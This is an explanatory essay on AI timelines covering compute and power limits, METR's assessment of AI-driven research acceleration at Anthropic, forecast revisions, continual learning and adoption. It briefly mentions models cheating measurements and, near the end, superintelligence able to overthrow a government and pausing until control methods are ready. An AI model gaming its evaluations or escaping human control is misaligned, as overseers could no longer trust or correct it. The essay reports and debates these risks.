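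The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the world's stock of chips is now growing 2.5-fold a year. Companies can keep this up for a while by devoting more of their chips to one run or by training for longer. But if runs don't get longer, the largest run's share of the world's chips doubles every year at these rates. A share of 1% would reach 100% in less than seven years.

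### How long a thousandfold rise takes

If computation grows *c* times a year and algorithms improve *a* times a year, effective compute grows *c* × *a* times a year. The time it takes to grow a thousandfold is

*T* = ln 1000 / (ln *c* + ln *a*).

A thousandfold is also the step in lesson length from one of Cotra's neural network anchors to the next.

| Growth in computation per year | Gain from algorithms per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to a thousandfold rise |
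|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 6 times | 24 times | 2.2 |
| 2.5 times | 6 times | 15 times | 2.6 |
| 4 times | 3 times | 12 times | 2.8 |
| None | 6 times | 6 times | 3.9 |
| None | 3 times | 3 times | 6.3 |

If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, stopping all growth in computation lengthens the wait from 2.2 years to 3.9. If stopping that growth also halves the yearly improvement in algorithms, to threefold, the wait becomes 6.3 years. The main disagreement about a hardware slowdown is therefore over how much it would slow algorithmic progress.

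### Limits on money, power and chips

Training runs cannot keep growing fourfold a year for long. A large data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. After four years of fourfold growth, a training run would need a data centre with 256 times the computing power. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, that data centre would cost about $3 trillion, roughly a tenth of annual US economic output. With today's chips, it would also need about 280 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that all the world's AI now draws tens of gigawatts. Chips become more efficient with each generation, but not nearly fast enough to close that gap in four years.

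In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, leaving them more dependent on savings and borrowing. Large cloud companies have already sold bonds to pay for data centres. Construction won't necessarily stop, but companies that depend on lenders can run out of money sooner than companies that spend their own profits.

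Demand for AI, by contrast, gives companies revenue and a reason to buy more chips. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that customers' use of AI appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. That growth also raises the cost of keeping chips for research.

### The yearly chance of arrival

Many forecasters expect these limits to start to matter around 2030. Greenblatt thought in 2025 that growth in computation would probably begin to slow in about four years. If AGI has not arrived by then, each later year will bring a smaller rise in effective compute and so a smaller chance of passing whatever level AGI requires.

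Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold rise in effective compute has a 10% chance of producing AGI. Growth of 24 times a year amounts to 1.38 tenfold rises, so the annual chance is about 14%. If computation stops growing but algorithms still improve sixfold a year, the annual chance falls to 8%. If algorithms improve only threefold, it is 5%.

Cotra's 2022 forecast put the chance of transformative AI at 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The chance of it arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, therefore drops from about 6% in the late 2030s to about 2% in the 2040s. A commenter called this drop surprisingly steep. Cotra replied that spending could rise quickly while it was still small, but that by the 2040s or 2050s companies would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep multiplying that. The commenter agreed that growth must slow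 at some point, but objected that nobody knows when, and that averaging over the possible dates makes the decline more gradual. The same objection applies to predicting a slowdown in 2030.

A slowdown in spending would also take time to have its full effect, because a company that buys the same number of chips every year still adds to its total. That total might grow by 50% one year, 33% the next and 25% the year after.

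The usual reply to this argument is that algorithms can keep improving after hardware stops growing. Anthropic's recent models, which came from relatively small training runs, support this. However, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Some algorithms also save more computation in large training runs than in small ones, so their measured benefit comes partly from growth in computation. Davidson gives an invented example in which a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations one year, then uses new algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a better one the next. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. Tested at the old scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. A similar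 correction would reduce a sixfold yearly efficiency gain to 4.5-fold. With computation held constant, a thousandfold gain would then take 4.6 years instead of 3.9. Davidson thinks the true effect is small, because companies probably measure their gains every few months, before training runs have grown much.

The need for experiments may matter more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model, borrowed from Greenblatt, in which

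speed of progress in algorithms ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

In this model, quadrupling the number of research chips makes progress 1.9 times as fast if labour stays the same. With a fixed number of chips, doubling the speed of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. Companies could hardly hire skilled researchers at that rate for long, but AI might be able to supply the labour.

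## When AI speeds up AI research

Researchers at AI companies improve algorithms by thinking of ideas and testing them. If AI does some of that work, each improvement produces a better AI, which can help find the next improvement. AI researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Some forecasters expect it to end in an intelligence explosion, meaning progress that keeps accelerating until AI reaches superintelligence. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project made its forecasts earlier by about a year or more because of evidence that the loop had begun.

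### When the loop accelerates

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three stages. A more capable AI does more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable AI. The loop can weaken at any stage. Extra labour adds little if researchers are already waiting for chips to run their experiments, and the same effort achieves less over time because people find the easy ideas first. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that physicists who thought twice as fast would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time, because factories would still have needed years to produce the uranium and plutonium.

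Greenblatt's formula, in which the speed of algorithmic progress grows with labour to the power 0.55, gives a simple test of whether the loop accelerates. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research. Each doubling in the efficiency of algorithms multiplies the research labour by *a*, and the next doubling needs *d* times as much research as the last. It then takes

*d* / *a*^0.55

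times as long. Progress accelerates if the result is below 1 and slows down if it is above 1. The table uses invented values for both factors.

| Labour after each doubling | Next doubling 1.3 times as hard | 1.6 times as hard | Twice as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 0.89 | 1.09 | 1.37 |
| 4 times as much | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

At 0.89, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, so even an unlimited number of doublings would take only about nine times as long as the first. At 1.09, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI still does all the research. Forecasters have only rough estimates of *a* and *d*, so they can agree that AI will automate research and still disagree about whether an explosion follows. More chips make acceleration easier because they allow more experiments.

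AI can also speed up research well before it can do all the research itself. If AI made every researcher twice as fast and then stopped improving, the pace of progress would jump, then gradually slow as the remaining ideas became harder to find. A faster pace therefore shows that AI is helping, but not that the loop can sustain itself.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of whether AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing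 power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

METR's main public measurement comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

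The shape of the trend is also disputed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data fitted quite well with a sudden jump when Anthropic developed its larger Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump from a larger model is a one-off gain, so it is weaker evidence about future progress than a steeper slope. dprkay still thought METR was probably right that the pace had roughly doubled, but suspected that this was recent and that the pace for much of 2026 was nearer 1.5 times the old rate. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a jump and no other change. The steeper slope appears once the graph includes the company's unreleased models.

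METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the first increase in late 2025. It also found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) cites this as one reason the report is significant despite its limitations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes one of those limitations, which is that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and not to messier work.

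Readers cannot check the guess of 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, which it used to avoid helping other AI developers, and METR says it redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. It listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR has some reputation to lose by being wrong, and it has disclosed awkward facts, such as a team member's rejected job offer from Anthropic. But its staff disagreed on some points, and much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

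Tadepalli objects that the 80% figure leaves out the computing power used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips, and those chips also speed up progress. Counting them reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In Greenblatt's formula, for example, doubling both labour and research computing power doubles the speed of progress. Labour supplies 55% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, and some of the labour comes from newly hired people.

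METR's finding about training computation does not refute this objection, because a company can use more chips for experiments without making its training runs grow faster. But if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause. The distinction matters most for forecasting, because AI can keep adding labour as it improves, while extra chips cost money and depend on a supply that other companies also compete for.

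In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

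### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a four-step calculation to estimate how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

First, Cotra assumes that AI has roughly doubled growth in effective compute by speeding up algorithmic progress alone, while growth in training computation has not sped up. Algorithmic progress must therefore have sped up by more than a factor of two. If algorithms used to supply half of the growth, they must now improve three times as fast, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If they supplied two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of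 it AI caused.

The second step assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms. In a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard way for economists to combine inputs, the speed of algorithmic progress is then proportional to the square root of labour (an exponent of 0.5). Making progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra's result depends heavily on this assumption. The same speedup would take about 3.5 to 7.4 times as much labour with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, and 10 to 39 times as much with an exponent of 0.3, for research that depends more on experiments.

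Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers grows at about the old rate, so AI has to provide an ever larger uplift just to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because progress at Anthropic has been faster for months, but calls the new figure very uncertain.

Finally, Cotra compares the result with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about 12. The two numbers are close, but staff estimates are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR's own research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

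Cotra compares a tenfold labour uplift to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This is more than giving each researcher a team of ten, since teams waste time coordinating. If a fifth of a researcher's essential work went no faster than before, the researcher would be only five times as fast even if the rest were instant. A tenfold uplift therefore requires AI to speed up nearly everything, or to do enough extra work of one kind to make up for what it cannot do.

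The first assumption also matters. If AI is responsible for only half of the doubling, on a logarithmic scale, and the rest comes from computing power for experiments and other factors, then AI alone makes progress 1.4 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of the growth, they must improve 1.8 times as fast to achieve this, which takes 3.3 times as much labour instead of nine. These figures don't account for ideas becoming harder to find.

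In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's code output to estimate how much AI was speeding up research. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI had not sped up any other part of the work. In a Cobb-Douglas model, this gives an uplift of 8 to the power 0.5, or about 2.8.

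Kwa also tested what would happen if work other than coding were a bottleneck. Suppose code is useless without a matching amount of thinking, and each originally took half the time. Even if AI wrote code instantly, researchers could at most double their thinking by moving their coding hours to it, so they would need only twice as much code. The observed eightfold increase therefore rules out a strict bottleneck, provided the extra code is useful. Under the less extreme assumptions Kwa tried, the uplift stayed within 3% of 2.8.

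Much of the code may not be useful. AI often uses more lines than people do for the same task. In an earlier METR trial, programmers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. The middle estimate, 1.8, would mean that Anthropic's useful output had grown by a factor of 4.4 instead of eight, which would lower the uplift to 2.1. If half of the remaining code added nothing, because people now build things that weren't worth building before, the uplift would be about 1.5. Kwa thought the uplift was probably above two, with a central estimate of about 2.5, but some colleagues disagreed.

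These numbers are lower than Cotra's partly because they come from the spring and count only coding. In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes algorithms improve 1.8 times as fast, which would make overall progress 1.4 times as fast if algorithms supplied half of it. For Cotra's estimate to be right, the uplift must have risen from about three to ten in roughly six months, or AI must have helped a lot with work other than coding. Both are possible, but public evidence supports an uplift well above two much better than it supports ten.

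Davidson concludes from METR's report that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he is now less sure that an intelligence explosion will follow. A modest rise in capability produced a lot of research labour, so the first stage of the loop looks much stronger than he had believed. The pace of progress has also roughly doubled without a shortage of computing power for experiments, which rules out the view that such a shortage would prevent any large speed-up. A shortage could still appear later, when AI labour has grown much further and the number of chips has not kept up.

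### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

The AI Futures Model simulates the loop. It estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then models how AI speeds up coding and later the rest of research. It takes a range of values for each uncertain input, such as how quickly ideas become harder to find, and produces a distribution of dates.

In April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. The group's new model, released in December 2025, gave later dates. The medians for an Automated Coder then moved earlier twice.

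| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision relied mainly on time horizons. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also decided that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year, not three, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. His date therefore changed because of this judgement as well as the new measurements.

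By August the authors wanted a method that did not depend on choosing a target horizon. Lifland and colleagues added one based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a programmer. They assume that the uplift minus one, which is the extra speed AI provides, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the extra speed, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, so the wait is

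5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028.

The starting value is hard to estimate. Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of about 4 in April, whereas a METR experiment found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With the same doubling time and target, uplift reaches the target in September 2027 if it starts at 4 and in May 2029 if it starts at 1.2.

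The authors were somewhat encouraged that this method gave similar dates to time horizons and to a third method based on AI companies' revenue, but they remained very uncertain. Lifland's 80% interval for an Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030.

METR's report appeared less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times, five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had also expected less, with a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

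On 10 November the group announced that all its authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of one by the end of 2028 at 50%. The new forecast drew on several methods, whose central dates are listed below.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |
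| Extending recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending growth in the uplift gained from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

Most of the methods extend a recent trend and leave out any further speed-up from AI, which would tend to make their dates too late. The methods are also less independent than they look, since several use Anthropic's data or its employees' opinions. The forecasters named METR's report as the biggest single influence on their forecasts, so an error in it would affect much of the revision. They also called their attempt to explain the earlier model's failure highly preliminary.

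The February date is also weak because keeping only simulations that match an acceleration of 1.7 treats that figure as a fact, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3 times. In an invented example, METR would find an acceleration this large 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. Someone who initially thought it 4% likely to be real should then raise their estimate to only 14%. Better evidence would justify a higher estimate, and the authors did have other reasons for moving their dates. When they also required the simulations to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because this implied slower growth than in most simulations that matched only the November figure.

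### How well AI does research

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic made a similar distinction in April when describing its Mythos Preview model, saying that AI was mainly speeding up the execution of engineering work, not research judgement.

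Agents also fail at many smaller tasks. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The company's researchers often run several agents at once, so they can still save time if they can check the results quickly. Suppose each task would take a person three hours, and 46% of agents' attempts succeed. If checking each attempt takes half an hour, each finished task takes about 1.1 hours of checking on average. If checking takes an hour and a half, that rises to 3.3 hours, which is longer than the person would take to do the task alone.

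OpenAI reports that its researchers now write code faster and run more experiments, but it expects a smaller speedup in overall progress because research has many other potential bottlenecks. Checking results could be one of them. If a company runs thousands of AI experiments and people have to check every claim to know which results to believe, their time limits how fast the research can go.

Naam argues that companies' internal records undermine forecasts of imminent superintelligence, including the AI Futures Project's November revision. The tasks that AI can do with 80% success in the *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times as long as those it can do at that rate inside OpenAI and Google. Naam thinks this is because real research is messier than a benchmark, where a computer can mark each answer right or wrong.

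METR studied Anthropic, but Naam's argument uses little if any evidence from that company, because Anthropic has published less detailed data than OpenAI. Anthropic's models may be ahead of OpenAI's and Google's on research. Naam wants Anthropic to publish comparable figures, which would also help readers judge METR's estimate.

The records from OpenAI and Google can also fit with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model without human help. Researchers at Anthropic, however, saw signs that this could change soon. A person who chooses the experiments can work much faster with an AI that writes the code and runs them. AI can also make up for some poor judgement by trying many more ideas, at least when experiments take few resources and the results are easy to score.

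A Superhuman AI Researcher, however, would need good judgement of its own. In the median simulation behind the February 2027 date, AI's research judgement already matched a median researcher's by September 2026. That would mean it improved quickly after April, when Anthropic still saw most of the speed-up in engineering. If AI did not reach that level by September, the February date is probably too early.

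## Missing abilities, slow adoption and deliberate delay

A forecaster can accept METR's evidence from Anthropic and still expect extremely powerful AI to take a long time to arrive. AI may lack an ability that faster research will not produce soon. Businesses may take decades to make good use of AI that already exists, and governments or companies may slow its development on purpose.

### Learning on the job

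The best-known argument that AI models lack an important ability comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast. By June 2025, he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help make the show, for example by tidying transcripts and choosing clips (Patel, 2025). The models were moderately good at these tasks, but they didn't get better with practice. A human editor notices what works with the audience and improves over months. A model can pick up someone's preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends.

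Users can leave the model written notes for next time. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once, then giving the next beginner notes on that student's mistakes. Nobody would learn to play from such notes, however good they became.

Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped in 2025, existing models would have eliminated less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as well as a person by 2032. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that AI companies were paying for training environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. That would make little sense if AI were about to learn these skills on the job, as people do.

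Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, also thought the field needed new ideas. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that AI had been through an age of scaling, from about 2020 to 2025, and was returning to an age of research.

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Patel that people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something has gone well or badly and adjusting. AI can learn the same way through reinforcement learning, but it is worse at judging its own work and needs more examples. Greenblatt saw these as differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He also thought AI failed at many programming tasks for other reasons, and that it would probably automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as the best people.

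Developments in programming soon gave this view some support. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer agents, Karpathy said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin knew of no progress in on-the-job learning that could explain the change. More data and computing power had made the models less likely to go wrong at each step, until delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it oneself. But AI managers still struggled to run a real café and shop, where they had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

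Kokotajlo accepted that learning on the job mattered but expected AI to be able to do it sooner than Patel did, because automated research would speed up its development. Suppose the ability needs seven more years of research at the 2025 pace, in line with Patel's median. If research continues at that pace for three years and then speeds up tenfold, the remaining four years of work take about five months. The ability then arrives in late 2028 instead of 2032. Kokotajlo's own median was the end of 2028.

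### Why Patel changed his mind

In August 2026, Patel still thought that AI could not do whole jobs as well as people if it had to rely on notes from one session to the next (*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*). On 13 November, he forecast superintelligence by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Earlier in the year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is close to TED-AI and a lower bar than the AI Futures Project's superintelligence.

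Patel still thought that learning on the job mattered. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that AI was still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve famous mathematical problems but could not be his video editor. But he now thinks that AI may automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, and that the automated researchers will then find the missing abilities.

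Progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that these abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes its models measurably better. Trying a huge number of combinations of known ideas could therefore be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

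Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Its main technique, called attention, was already in use. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

Patel also relies on evidence from inside the companies. Besides METR's report, he cites OpenAI's figures for the 10% of its researchers who use AI most. Their use of coding agents rose from about $1,000 to more than $7,000 a day over the summer of 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's figures measure how much AI the researchers used, not how much they achieved with it, and Anthropic's depend on what it counts as leading.

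One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that much of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measurements that a model cannot cheat. Patel answered that several good measurements already exist. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. These tests measure broad ability, but none directly shows whether an AI editor would understand its employer's tastes after six months. Patel's argument holds only if improvement on such tests carries over to ordinary jobs.

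Patel's forecast also requires research to speed up much more. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took about six years. METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, so the pace would still have to triple.

### Researchers who still have doubts

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips together. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to produce models that are dramatically different in nature. He suspects that leading researchers expect AI to surpass them because they are watching it become so good at engineering.

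*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI as more AI research, which would go quickly once AI did all of it. Many people with later forecasts think the step also requires data from other fields, which automated researchers may be unable to produce, so METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds.

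Patel has some evidence against them. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and from generating artificial data, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other subjects. This is a reasonable answer for text on the internet, but it is less convincing for skills that people learn at work and seldom write down.

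In the earlier calculation, automated research cut the last four years of work to five months because all of it became ten times as fast. If two of those years were spent gathering experience in real workplaces, and AI could not speed that up, the work would take 2.2 years and the ability would arrive in the autumn of 2030.

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI is improving quickly but doubts that it will set off an intelligence explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10 to 20% chance that better AI, working with a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data, will produce such an explosion within three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while his old median for remote work alone was 2045.

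Erdil can hold a later date and still take seriously the chance of a very different world by 2030. A constant chance of about 5% a year gives even odds by 2040, and it also gives 14% over three years. That falls within his range for an explosion, although the two events are different.

Slow progress in robotics would delay the automation of all work much more than it would delay TED-AI, which requires only cognitive abilities. Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, but automating all work also requires building enough machines for warehouses, hospitals and building sites.

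### From ability to use

AI could have every ability on these lists and still take a long time to change the economy. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and people deciding to use those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. They expected the economic effects to take decades.

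Electricity is their main precedent. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* describes the economist Paul David's finding that it took nearly half a century to reorganise American factories around the dynamo, which dates from the 1870s. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through overhead shafts and belts. At first, many owners just replaced the engine with an electric motor, which changed little. Productivity rose much more once every machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in a new building.

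A new technology also has little effect on total output while the industries that use it are small. If an industry makes up 2% of the economy, doubling its output adds only about 2% to the total. The IMF (2025) cites this as one reason steam power did little for British productivity until after 1830.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with three older inventions. The light bulb made people more productive, but productivity growth fell back once everyone had one. The dynamo had longer-lasting effects because it led to many other inventions, and the microscope helped scientists make new discoveries. AI that speeds up AI research would be more like the microscope, so the history of electric factories may be a poor guide to how fast AI itself will improve.

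The evidence on adoption is mixed. In slides that predate the latest agents, Narayanan gives an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which is too little use to have replaced many workers. If the technology saved a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity would rise by 0.125% to 0.875%.

Sales have since grown extremely fast. In May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion and, according to Wiblin, had been growing at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. At that rate it would have passed world output in early 2028, so growth had to slow. Wiblin expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to exceed $200 billion by the end of 2026.

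That is still less than 0.2% of world output. Revenue is an imperfect measure, since customers may gain much more than they pay, or may be paying for experiments that fail. But if revenue tripled every year, it would reach 10% of today's world output in under four years, and if it doubled every year, in about six. Either would be far quicker than electrification, though programmers were unusually easy to sell to, and later customers will probably adopt AI more slowly.

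The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people will remain the obstacle to adopting AI. In *Human life in a post-AGI world*, he says some people at Anthropic expect society to rebuild itself around AI within a year or two, a view he considers very wrong. He notes that the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well.

Narayanan has since qualified the argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), he defended the framework "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. This is a large exception, because the shortest forecasts depend on recursive self-improvement. He still thinks that no achievement inside a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

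In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in November a new research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards extremely powerful AI. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. They also think institutions can remove some of the obstacles to adoption. For example, AI may discover drugs faster than doctors can test them, because trials take years, so the three researchers want to know whether trials could be faster too.

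### Why AI companies are ahead

Slow adoption should delay the automation of AI research much less than it delays changes in the wider economy. AI companies don't have to wait for a supplier, their staff know the technology well, and most of their work already happens on computers. They also use their best models before anyone else can. Patel notes that Anthropic began using Mythos internally in February 2026 and released it to the public in June.

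A hospital that wants to use AI has to protect patients' records, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. An AI company can try a new coding agent right away and throw out the results if they are bad. It also has a strong reason to hurry, because its competitors are doing the same.

Slow adoption mainly delays transformative AI, so a Superhuman AI Researcher, or even TED-AI, could arrive while most offices still work much as before. The gap between TED-AI and transformative AI could be decades long if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. It could be shorter if Patel is right, because AI that is better than any expert might also be better at reorganising companies and designing factories, though it would still need permission, materials and customers.

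Slow adoption could delay AI companies in two ways. It could reduce the revenue they need to pay for chips, and it could limit the experience in real workplaces that AI may need to become generally capable. In 2025 Patel imagined copies of one model learning thousands of jobs at once and pooling what they learned. If AI has to learn that way, businesses that refuse to use it would slow its improvement as well as its effects.

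### Slowing down on purpose

In 2026, people inside the AI companies began to call publicly for a way to control the pace of AI development. More than 1,350 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that calls for an international effort to develop the technical and political tools to do this. Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

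Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wants to pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and methods for keeping AI under control are ready, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He thinks that without any slowdown, there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year. Erdil, who expects it to take longer, thinks it is too early to pause.

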